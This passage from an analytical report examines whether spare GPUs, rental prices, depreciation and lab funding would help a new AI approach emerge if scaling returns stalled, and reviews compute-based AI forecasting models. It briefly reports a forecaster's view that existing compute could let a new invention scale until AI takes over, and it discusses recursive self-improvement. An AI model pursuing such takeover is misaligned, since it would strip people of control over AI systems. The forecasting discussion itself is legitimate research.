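| B200 | 7 September 2026 | $6.75 | Ornn's hourly price | 정 |
| B200 | 28 November 2026 | $9.52 | Implied price | EconoTimes |
| B300 | 28 November 2026 | $10.85 | Implied price | EconoTimes |

Even after the fall, the newer chips cost far more than in September. At late-2026 rents, a cloud company recovers the price of its chips in about nine months, according to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The fall also seems to have come more from supply than from disappointment with the models. New American rules stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia, which probably leaves more for everyone else. JPMorgan estimates that AI chip shipments will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

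*Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that prices on some long leases fell by 30–40% within a few weeks, while the published indexes held fairly steady. Both can be true because someone who signs a three-year lease now is mostly paying for computing in 2028 and 2029, so a long lease should get cheaper as soon as people expect a glut, even if chips are still scarce this month. The indexes also mostly cover specialist GPU rental companies, which are a small part of the market compared with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

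### Idle time, spare leases and chips in storage

This shortage is hard to reconcile with the popular claim that nearly all GPUs sit idle. The claim comes from Cast AI, which sells software to reduce that waste. Its co-founder Laurent Gil said that "95% of GPU capacity is doing nothing". ITOps Times describes the clusters behind the figure as "non-optimized", which presumably means that their owners weren't using such software. An employee of io.net, a network that rents out spare GPUs, repeated the figure in TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* and recommended such networks as the solution.

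The figure may well be right for the companies in the sample, but they are ordinary businesses rather than labs with big training clusters. Low use also doesn't make a chip available. If a bank rents 100 GPUs and uses them for just over an hour a day, it still pays for the whole day, and nobody else can use them unless the bank sublets them. This waste already exists without a stall, which wouldn't obviously increase it, and better scheduling software could reduce it at any time.

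Brokers told The Information, a technology news site, that AI startups were quietly trying to sublet servers they had overcommitted to (The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). One of these companies earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, so it isn't subletting because it is failing. It keeps paying rent while its servers stand idle between training runs. Researchers could use these gaps for many small experiments, which they can stop when the tenant needs the machines back, but the gaps would be much less suitable for a three-month training run.

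Other chips have never been switched on. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some of its sites weren't ready and had no electricity. Amazon wants these chips, but if a stall cancelled its plans for them, researchers would still need a site with enough power to run them.

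Unsold servers are better evidence of a surplus. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in the last weeks of November. Some sellers cut prices and delivery times to clear stock. But a few weeks of weak sales, just after new export rules and just before a new generation of chips, are weak evidence of a lasting surplus.

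### Why a returns stall might free few chips

SemiAnalysis claims that AI tools can be worth five to ten times what they cost. The firm is obviously enthusiastic about them, but if the tools are worth even two or three times their cost to many customers, those customers would keep paying after returns to scaling stalled, and companies that hadn't yet adopted the tools would have the same reason to start.

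Inference could use much of the freed hardware. Suppose a lab uses half its compute to serve customers and half for research and training, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025. If a stall left all of the research and training half idle, customer demand would only have to double to fill it. Lower prices would help demand grow. B200 rents rose 48% from late August while Anthropic's prices for the text its models process fell by almost half. Parekh takes this as a sign that people use more AI when it gets cheaper.

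There is some evidence that demand wouldn't keep the clusters busy. Faisal reports that OpenRouter and Ramp, two companies that can see what businesses spend on AI, have measured a stall in overall spending, because the price of using models keeps falling and use hasn't risen enough to compensate. Developers would also keep making existing models cheaper to run, and a model that needs half the compute per answer frees chips unless people ask it twice as many questions. Some of today's demand also depends on people expecting the next model to be better. A company rebuilding its software around AI agents in 2026 might not bother if it knew the agents would never become more reliable.

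A lab would in practice control any chips it freed. It could move them to a new approach in days, even if the market price didn't change, but it would give up the income they could earn. A lab that assigns 1,000 H100s to an untested algorithm for a year forgoes about $24 million at $2.74 an hour per chip. OpenAI or Google could afford that, but $2.4 billion for 100,000 H100s would be harder to justify unless small experiments had already gone well. If returns from scaling stalled, the search for new algorithms would therefore probably benefit first inside the big labs, and outsiders would see little change until prices fell.

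In an investment collapse, by contrast, the companies that pay to rent the clusters would run out of money. Labs that had been serving customers at a loss would have to raise their prices, which would reduce use, and they would also cut back on training. Cluster owners would then compete for the remaining renters.

### The lowest price an owner would accept

An owner who has already paid for a chip should keep renting it out as long as the rent covers the cost of running it. That cost is:

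hourly cost = power draw × cooling overhead × electricity price + hosting + staff

Nvidia's server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per GPU, including the GPU's share of the processors and fans. The table is based on the assumptions that cooling and other losses add 30% to the power draw, that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that the owner rents space for $150 a month per kilowatt of server power. The 10 cents for staff, repairs and networking is a guess.

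| Cost | Calculation | Per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.275 × 1.3 × $0.08 | $0.13 |
| Hosting | 1.275 × $150 ÷ 730 hours | $0.26 |
| Staff, repairs and networking | Assumed | $0.10 |
| Total | | $0.49 |

The October price of $2.74 was almost six times this, so rents could fall by 82% before this owner would save money by switching the chip off. An owner that has to pay for its own building anyway could ignore the hosting cost and keep the chip running at rents down to about 23 cents. Doubling the electricity price adds only 13 cents, so the result doesn't depend much on where the chips are.

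Competition from newer chips would force some old ones out of use earlier. A B200 uses about 1.8 kilowatts, counted in the same way, and costs about 65 cents an hour to run on these assumptions, but it does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations as an H100. If a glut drove B200 rents down to 65 cents an hour, a customer would pay at most about 28 cents an hour for an H100. The owner who rents space would then turn the H100 off, even though it still worked. A deep enough glut would therefore make computing very cheap but also leave fewer chips running.

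Owners with debts need to charge much more than the running cost. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives a price of up to $270,000 for a server with eight H100s in 2024, or about $34,000 per GPU before the cost of connecting the servers. If a small rental company borrowed all of that at 11% over five years, its first-year payments would be about $1.19 an hour per GPU. The running cost brings the total to $1.68, just under the $1.70 that H100s rented for at their low point in October 2025. Rents can fall well below that level only if lenders accept losses or somebody buys the chips cheaply after a default, as happened with the fibre networks.

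### How long the chips would last

Even cheap chips would be of little use if they wore out before a new algorithm was developed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, a year of training would have about one interruption for every eleven GPUs, or 9%. Technicians can repair many of these faults and a restart clears some, so the share of chips that fail permanently each year should be lower. Nobody has yet run H100s for seven years to find out whether failures become more common with age.

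Owners usually retire chips because better ones have come out, and their accounts show how soon they expect this. Companies depreciate a server by spreading its cost over its expected life. Microsoft, Google and the GPU rental company CoreWeave have used six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period from six years to five for some of its servers because of the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The choice has a large effect on profits, since a $270,000 server adds $45,000 a year to expenses over six years but $90,000 a year over three.

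Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against overpriced assets, accused the big technology companies in 2025 of choosing long depreciation periods to inflate their profits. He put the chips' useful life at two to three years. So far, chips have held their value for longer than that. The H100, released in 2022, rented for more in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, and some customers have renewed their leases through 2028. But these prices come from a shortage of new chips, which a stall might end, so they are weak evidence of what old chips would be worth in a glut.

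The surviving stock depends heavily on how quickly chips are retired. The table starts from the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents that existed in mid-2026 and assumes no further purchases.

| Retired each year | Left after three years | Left after seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73%, or 22 million | 48%, or 14 million |
| 25% | 42%, or 13 million | 13%, or 4 million |

Even the lowest figure, 4 million, is several times the number of chips that any leading lab, except perhaps Google, is thought to have had at the end of 2025. Those chips would be scattered, so someone would have to gather the working ones into a single cluster before a large training run could use them. If Byrnes is right that a new approach could mature within seven years, and its developers begin soon after a stall, the surviving chips could be useful to them at either rate.

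Other parts of the industry last much longer than GPUs. Lenders assume that data centres and power plants will last 15 years, but regard GPUs as too short-lived to finance on that basis, according to *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026). A newcomer that took over an old site could also avoid the wait for a new grid connection, which is four to seven years at North American utilities. Software lasts as long as people maintain it, and after a crash a few volunteers might keep the main tools working while the rest decays.

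Chip factories may matter most if the new algorithm is discovered late. Manufacturers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, nearly as many as would survive seven years at the lower retirement rate. If the factories stayed in business, they could replace the old stock with faster chips in about a year, and make a different design if the new algorithm needed one. A long slump would threaten this capacity too, since a manufacturer without orders for AI chips will use its production lines for something else.

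### Who would decide how the chips are used

Five large technology companies own most AI compute, and they can afford to wait for a better price. Burch and Margulies found that in mid-2026, companies with used H100s, including Meta, were hoarding them. An H100 earning $2 an hour was worth more to its owner in use than sold, and selling it could help a competitor. A glut would remove the first reason to keep the chips, but selling them could still help a competitor. Google might rather leave old chips unused than sell them at scrap value to a startup that hoped to make Google's main product obsolete.

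Specialist rental companies, known as neoclouds, depend much more on borrowed money. A neocloud usually sets up a separate company to hold the chips and the customers' contracts. These contracts typically oblige customers to pay whether or not they use the chips. Lenders rely on that income because they expect the chips to lose value quickly. If the neocloud defaults, the lenders can take over the separate company and collect the payments. A neocloud's bankruptcy therefore need not free any chips for other uses, as long as the customer can pay.

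If a customer failed, that might not free many chips either. Labs tend to sign leases of four or five years for clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, and a large cloud company often signs in the lab's place and passes the compute on to it. If the lab then collapsed, the cloud company would still owe the rent and would look for other uses for the chips. This backing reassures lenders, since most banks still understand little about the market for AI computing, as SemiAnalysis noted in an article on GPU loans. Nvidia has also promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers, according to CFi.CN. In a crash, Nvidia might end up responsible for many of its own old chips, and it would have good reason to keep them from undercutting its new ones.

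Small neoclouds are the most likely source of cheap clusters. They pay 11% or more on their debts, against about 9% for established neoclouds, and their customers are often startups that could fail in the same crash. Burch and Margulies expect many of these companies to disappear within three to five years. But many of them run clusters that draw no more than a few megawatts, and one megawatt supplies only about 600 H100s. Such clusters would be excellent for testing ideas but of little use for the scale-up phase, which would require the agreement of one of the largest operators.

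Linda Li of Re-Teck, which handles used electronics, argues that owners who don't plan a second use for hardware before they install it can be left with valuable machines standing idle (Vincent, 2026, *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). Her company sells that kind of planning, but HIVE's slow conversion of its mining GPUs fits her argument.

### What labs with other approaches have raised

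Bouchard argued that people with unfashionable ideas can't get the money to try them, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has made a similar complaint. The sums investors put into new labs in 2025 and 2026 look like strong evidence against both claims.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised its $3 billion without a product or a public account of its method. Yann LeCun, who left Meta because he thinks language models are a dead end, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 for AMI Labs. It is developing "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change instead of predicting the next word. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised about $1.1 billion in spring 2026 to build systems that learn from their own experience rather than from human writing. Flapping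 Airplanes, a smaller lab with much less famous founders, raised $180 million to find ways to train models on far less data.

Most labs of this kind rent their chips. Safe Superintelligence uses TPUs through Google's cloud service, and both Nvidia and Google's parent company have invested in it. SemiAnalysis reports that smaller labs usually sign leases of one to three years, but that during the shortage more of them agreed to terms of over four years and paid more than 20% in advance. According to Patel and Nishball, some venture capital firms build clusters for the companies they invest in. A startup can then borrow 500 or 1,000 GPUs for a short time, well below the market price, in exchange for shares.

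A billion dollars would pay for a lot of research at current prices. Half of it would rent about 180 million GPU-hours on H100s at $2.74 an hour, or nearly 7,000 GPUs running continuously for three years. That would cover over 800 training runs of 3 × 10²³ FLOP each, the forum commenter's estimate for a human lifetime of learning. But a billion dollars would not cover a scale-up on the newest terms. The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic gave up would cost $2.2 billion a year at SpaceX's asking price, so the full billion would rent them for less than six months.

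Bouchard and Sutton's objection still holds in a narrower form. Sutskever, LeCun and Silver were among the most famous researchers in the field before they sought funding. Their success shows that investors will back an unusual idea from a celebrated person, and Flapping Airplanes suggests that, in a boom, investors will occasionally back one from someone less famous. But the famous researchers' success is not evidence that the unknown researcher Bouchard had in mind could raise money. These labs are also closer to the mainstream than their founders' criticisms of language models might suggest, because reinforcement learning and world models are old ideas with many supporters.

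### Whether money would disappear before prices fell

The number of chips a lab can rent is its compute budget divided by the rental price. A crash would reduce both, and the lab could rent more chips only if the price fell by a larger percentage than the budget. If H100 rents dropped from $2.74 an hour to the running cost of 49 cents, a lab could lose 82% of its compute budget and still rent as many GPUs as before.

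Salaries wouldn't fall nearly as far as GPU prices. The lab with $1 billion would spend half on compute and half on people and everything else. If its founders could raise only $200 million after a crash and divided it the same way, they could rent about 204 million GPU hours at 49 cents an hour, slightly more than the original lab, but employ only a fifth as many researchers. Since a search made up of small tests tends to run short of researchers before chips, the new lab would probably search more slowly than the original, despite having more compute.

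Investors can stop funding startups within weeks, while existing contracts fix rents for years. A lab that signed a three-year lease in 2026 would still owe boom-time rent after its next funding round failed. Labs that had raised money just before the crash and signed only short leases would benefit most. If rents fell to the cost of running the hardware, such a lab with $1 billion could rent SpaceX's 50,000 H200s for more than four years, provided SpaceX accepted that price.

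The late months of 2026 give a faint idea of how lease prices and lab funding might move together. Some long leases became 30–40% cheaper, while OpenAI was reportedly having trouble closing a funding round even after cutting its target by a third, from $30 billion to $20 billion. If prices and funding fell by similar amounts, a lab could rent about as many chips as before but would have less money for staff. But these two figures come from a few weeks in which nothing had collapsed, and OpenAI, which builds large language models, is hardly typical of the labs that would be looking for a successor to them.

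If returns from scaling stalled without a collapse, alternative approaches would be better off than they would be in a collapse. Investors who still believed in AI would have a reason to move their money from bigger language models to other ideas. Investors put billions into such ideas in 2026, even while language models were improving. Cluster rents might not fall much, but the labs pursuing these ideas would have more money to spend.

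Many university groups depend on grants rather than venture capital, so their salaries might survive a crash that ruined the startups. Burch and Margulies note that universities typically need only a few servers, drawing less than 100 kilowatts. That is enough power for about 60 H100s, which would cost $1.4 million a year at October's price and about $260,000 at the running cost. A research group with an unfashionable idea usually can't raise $1.4 million, but it might raise $260,000.

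## What forecasting models say about a slowdown

Several forecasters have estimated how much AI progress depends on compute. Most of their models describe a compute slowdown rather than a returns stall, but their equations can also be used to estimate roughly what a one-time gain in chips would do.

### Why so much of the probability falls before 2030

Many forecasters think a breakthrough is more likely in any one year before about 2030 than in any one year after, because the inputs to AI research are growing unusually fast and can't do so for long. *The case for AGI by 2030* attributes recent progress to larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and software that lets models carry out long tasks, and calls the next five years "especially crucial". Similarly, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, said its forecast has a long tail of late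 dates because it expects growth in compute and the number of researchers to slow over time.

Suppose AI will reach some level of ability once developers train a model with enough compute, but nobody knows how much is enough. A forecaster might give each further tenfold increase a 20% chance of being enough. If training compute grows 3.55-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years, so the chance is about 11% a year. If growth then drops to 1.4-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes nearly seven years, and the chance drops to about 3% a year.

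That reasoning covers only the progress developers can make by scaling up. The chance that someone invents a new approach depends more on how many experiments researchers run, and they could keep running just as many if the stock of chips stopped growing. A forecast based only on growth in compute therefore leaves out much of what researchers might do with the existing chips.

### When growth in compute might slow

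Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute would grow more slowly because bigger projects take longer to build. Investors who are unsure of the returns won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, wait until the new model reaches customers, and then decide about the next step. How long they wait depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a project to releasing the model.

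| A lab's investment in compute | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

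Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in computing investment adds about a year to lead times. At the time of its forecast, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the total would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. It conceded that builders can sometimes go much faster, as xAI did when it finished Colossus in 122 days. OpenAI's spending hasn't shown the slowdown yet.

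The lead times are more useful than the forecast for judging reuse. If returns stalled, developers whose new algorithm needed a $10–30 billion data centre could save two or three years by using one that already existed. This is probably the clearest estimate of what the leftover hardware is worth in the scale-up phase, though it assumes that the algorithm suits the site and that the owner agrees to let them use it. Researchers in the search phase would save almost no time, because they can rent the few GPUs they need within days.

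In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov forecast that limits on spending would slow the growth of training compute. He calculated that the largest training systems would become about 160 times faster between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55 times faster each year, while their cost rose about 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He doubted that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become a huge commercial success. Once spending stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips became more cost-effective, at about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

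He also expected natural text to run out. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 or 2029 might need 1,400 trillion tokens, which developers could supply only by repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times. The returns stall he describes here also depends on reinforcement learning failing to create new abilities at scale. That was an open question in early 2025, but models' later results in mathematics and programming make such a failure much less likely.

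Commenters disputed the size of the slowdown. One used factory output and chip design to estimate growth of about 1.55-fold a year after 2028. Nesov found this rate plausible, and it would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Another commenter argued that if spending on chips levelled off, chip designers' research budgets would too, and chips might almost stop improving.

A third commenter expected AI progress to slow two or three years after compute growth did, because labs take time to learn how to use what they have. They guessed, with low confidence, that if all hiring and compute growth stopped at once, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow by half.

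Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026) puts the sharpest slowdown in 2032 and after, when owners will be retiring old chips nearly as fast as factories make new ones. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Nesov expects language models to be able to train their own successors by 2028–2032. But they would learn slowly, because gaining a deep new skill would require training the next model, which takes weeks or months. They might therefore invent a better kind of AI no faster than people would. Without such an invention, progress would depend on robots building more factories, which might multiply the supply of compute about 1,000-fold by 2044–2050.

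Nesov, however, allows for an invention at any time, one that "very quickly scales, given all the compute". In the comments he adds that current compute already seems enough to scale such an invention to the point where AI could take over. He gives a 50% chance of takeoff, the rapid rise to superintelligence, by 2032, or about 11% a year if the yearly chance is constant over six years. He doesn't examine whether the invention would run well on existing chips, so he assumes much of what the reuse argument has to establish.

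Readers objected that a few decades without anything substantively new would be the longest such gap since before people could fly. Nesov replied that he had called this only "not too unlikely", and that in some sense it took more than 60 years to invent the transformer. A reader answered that a transformer would have been useless until computers could run one with tens of millions of parameters. If good ideas often become useful only when hardware improves, a large stock of chips should make discoveries more likely. But ideas that need no more compute than the first transformer have been testable for almost a decade, and no one has found a successor to it.

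Another commenter attributed over 90% of algorithmic progress to growth in compute, close to the share that Gundlach and colleagues found to depend on scale. Others doubted that chip production would slow so much, since manufacturers can build more factories and Google and Chinese companies make chips too. Nesov thinks the limit will be the number of EUV machines, which print the finest details on chips, because transistors no longer shrink much and newer processes need more EUV time per wafer.

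### A model of compute and time horizon

An AI agent's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes at a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked how this trend would change if compute grew more slowly. They used two equations:

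Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. A, the algorithmic multiplier, measures how much algorithmic improvements multiply the effect of that compute, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. E is experimental compute. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments speed up progress. At λ = 0.5, quadrupling E doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β sets how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better.

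If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been roughly constant. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45. If training and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

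The researchers tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, so if γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points, and 95% after an adjustment for the balance between parameters and training text. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, which may indicate diminishing returns. The researchers inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks and don't regard the test as decisive.

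The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. Agents would then be able to complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens during the slowdown. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

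These dates may be hard to check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

The main model leaves out labour as a limit on progress, so neither more researchers nor AI agents that do research can speed up algorithmic progress without more experimental compute. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers to the model, using OpenAI's headcount, which had grown 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI agents may add labour much faster than hiring does.

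This disagreement sharpened after METR reviewed Anthropic and found progress at about twice its old pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026) replied in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this extra compute brings the share due to AI below half.

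Tadepalli assumes that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, doubling compute while keeping labour constant makes progress 37% faster, and increasing compute tenfold makes it 2.8 times as fast.

### What a one-time gain in chips would do

Whitfill and colleagues' equation for A can be extended to leftover chips, which they don't consider. The calculation below illustrates this with assumed inputs and is not one of their results.

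Let g be the growth rate of A. The equation makes g proportional to A^(−β) E^λ. If E stops growing when the stall begins, g keeps falling because A keeps rising:

dg/dt = −βg²

g(t) = g₀/(1 + βg₀t)

Here g₀ is the growth rate just before the stall and t is the number of years since. g₀ equals λ/β times g_E, the growth rate of experimental compute before the stall, so βg₀ equals λg_E. If E was growing fourfold a year, g_E is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. With λ = 0.5, algorithmic progress would slow to 59% of its old pace after one year, 42% after two and 22% after five.

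Now suppose freed chips multiply E by m at the moment of the stall. The growth rate jumps to m^λ times g₀, then starts to fall. It returns to the old pace after

t = (1 − m^(−λ))/(λg_E)

At λ = 0.5, this takes about 5 months if the chips double E and 12 months if they multiply it by ten.

| λ | Progress halves without extra chips | Back to the old pace with twice the chips | Back to the old pace with ten times the chips |
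|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35 months | 5.5 months | 15 months |
| 0.4 | 22 months | 5.2 months | 13 months |
| 0.5 | 17 months | 5.1 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 9 months | 4.3 months | 8 months |

A higher λ makes the jump bigger but also makes it fade sooner, because the old pace depended more on growing compute. For any λ, the return takes no longer than the old growth would have needed to supply the same chips. At fourfold growth a year, that limit is 6 months for twice the chips and 20 months for ten times as many. The commenter's guess that progress would halve in two or three years implies a λ of about 0.24 to 0.36.

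These periods understate the benefit, because progress would stay ahead of where it would have been without the extra chips. If E is constant over time, multiplying it by m divides the time to each later improvement by m^λ. With λ = 0.5, improvements that would have taken five years take 3.5 years with twice as many chips and 1.6 years with ten times as many.

A lab might find it hard to double E. If it used 90% of its research and training compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, cancelling those runs would raise E by only 11%, enough to keep progress above the old pace for less than a month. To double E, it would also have to take chips from customers who still wanted them. Research on an unfashionable approach could gain much more, since its E would rise 100-fold if its share of a lab's experiment compute went from 1% to 100%. But the equation was fitted to the steady progress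 of language models, so it is a poor guide to a field that has had almost no compute.

The equation also can't represent a new approach that scales differently, because it describes smooth progress. A discovery like the transformer changes how much each extra chip improves performance. In Y = F(AC), the horizon depends only on the product of A and C, so if a returns stall means that raising C no longer raises Y, raising A doesn't either. Better versions of the same algorithms would save money but wouldn't end the stall. Researchers would have to find a new F, and the equation doesn't predict how long that would take.

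### Frozen and reduced compute in the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a more detailed forecast, usually called the AI Futures Model, which includes the labour of both people and AI systems. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI that programs so well that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

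In one set of runs, with settings chosen by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the Automated Coder arrived in 2030 if compute kept growing. If growth in research and training compute stopped at the start of 2027, it arrived in 2039. If growth stopped at the start of 2029, it arrived in March 2031, about a year late. The delay was shorter because by 2029 the lab would have many more chips and less progress left to make. The 2029 stop still lengthened the step from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1.3 years to four.

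These runs assume that ten times the experimental compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4. Existing chips stay in use but the stock stops growing, so the runs describe an extreme compute slowdown and give no direct estimate for a returns stall.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a new version of a forecasting model that simulates the training run, so a new algorithm helps only with computation done after its discovery. The previous version applied each new algorithm to all the training compute a lab had ever spent, which implied that old AI models improved without further training. The change makes the forecasting model better suited to studying cuts in compute.

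A 2026 analysis with a similar modification compared two ways of reaching the same milestone. In one, a lab freezes its compute there. In the other, it loses nine tenths of its research and training compute at that point and then freezes the rest. The lab with less compute takes about six times as long to cover the next stretch of progress, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If compute falls by a factor of m, the steps of the analysis lead to

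slowdown = m^((λ + β)/(1 + β))

When β is very large, new algorithms are almost impossible to find, so progress depends on raw compute, and a tenfold cut makes progress ten times slower. When β is close to zero, only the loss of research productivity matters, and the same cut makes progress about 2.5 times slower at λ = 0.4.

The formula also applies to increases in compute. A group that permanently had ten times as much compute would progress about six times faster than it otherwise would, and a group with twice as much would progress about 1.7 times faster. These gains are larger than those from extra experiments alone because the group would also train its models with more compute. However, the analysis treats AI development as one continuous training run, so it leaves out the compute needed to start again from scratch. Developers of a new architecture would probably need that compute,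 which makes a large stock of chips more valuable to them than the formula implies.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and increasingly slowly after that. The model still gives a median date in 2032 for AI systems to automate 99% of AI research and development. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress or it hits a wall, which he describes as including a lack of architectural breakthroughs and of new ways to spend resources usefully. His forecast therefore relies on some new ideas, and he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

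The latest forecasts put the main milestones before any of these slowdowns. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI able to replace a lab's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They relied most on METR's findings at Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

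If the new dates are right, labs will have automated researchers before chips or money run short. But the forecasters couldn't settle on why their model had been so wrong. The new dates also come largely from extending recent trends, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if those trends broke.

### Stalls and stocks in the forecasts

The forecasts differ in what slows down and in how they treat chips that already exist.

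| Forecast | Kind of stall | Treatment of existing chips |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, lead times | Compute slowdown | Predicts how fast a lab's stock grows |
| Nesov, 2025 | Compute slowdown, with a returns stall if text runs out and reinforcement learning disappoints | Counts growth in the largest training system |
| Nesov, 2026 | Compute slowdown | Counts the stock and retirements, and expects an invention to scale on it |
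| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute slowdown | Forecast uses only growth, though the equation for A includes the level of E |
| METR, simpler model | Compute slowdown | Level of compute affects research output |
| AI Futures Model, frozen compute | Extreme compute slowdown | Stock stays in use |
| AI Futures Model, tenfold cut | Sudden loss of compute, as in an investment collapse or a deliberate cut | Compares a full stock with a tenth of it |

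Only Nesov's 2025 post comes close to describing a returns stall, and none of the forecasts estimates how likely one is. They also all leave out the possibility that chips become cheaper for outsiders, which an investment collapse might cause.

### Adding the chance of a new approach

A forecaster could deal with this by estimating two yearly chances, one for reaching a milestone by improving language models and one for somebody finding a new approach. In the scaling example, the first chance is 11% while compute grows quickly and 3% after it slows. If the second is 5% throughout, a figure chosen for illustration, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens in a given year is about 15% before the slowdown and 8% after it. That is a drop of about half, compared with almost three quarters in the scaling example alone.

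A report for Open Philanthropy offers a precedent for treating discovery as a series of trials. It considered estimating the chance of AGI by Laplace's rule, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures, but found severe problems with the calculation. One obvious difficulty is that the estimate depends on when counting starts. The rule gives about 8% for the next year after ten failed years, but 1.4% after seventy. The report then developed a wider family of such rules and chose among them using common sense and comparisons with other technologies.

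In a returns stall, the chance of success from improving language models drops to almost nothing, so the new approach matters most. If leftover hardware doubled experimental compute and λ were 0.5, the search for a new approach would go about 1.4 times faster, which might raise the yearly chance of a discovery from 5% to 7%. Existing data centres might also cut the time needed to scale up the approach from three years to one. The table gives the chance that developers find and scale up a new approach within ten years of the stall.

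| | 5% chance of discovery a year | 7% chance of discovery a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up takes three years | 30% | 40% |
| Scale-up takes one year | 37% | 48% |

If scaling up takes three years, for example, the discovery has to come within seven years. With a 5% chance each year, the probability of that is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

The 48% is probably too high even on these assumptions, since many of the chips would be out of service by the time of a late discovery. If researchers are short of ideas rather than compute, the yearly chance of a discovery stays at 5% and the hardware only shortens the scale-up, so the total is at most 37%. Byrnes and Bouchard's dispute about seven years also concerned the time after a discovery, so settling it would not establish the yearly chance of one.

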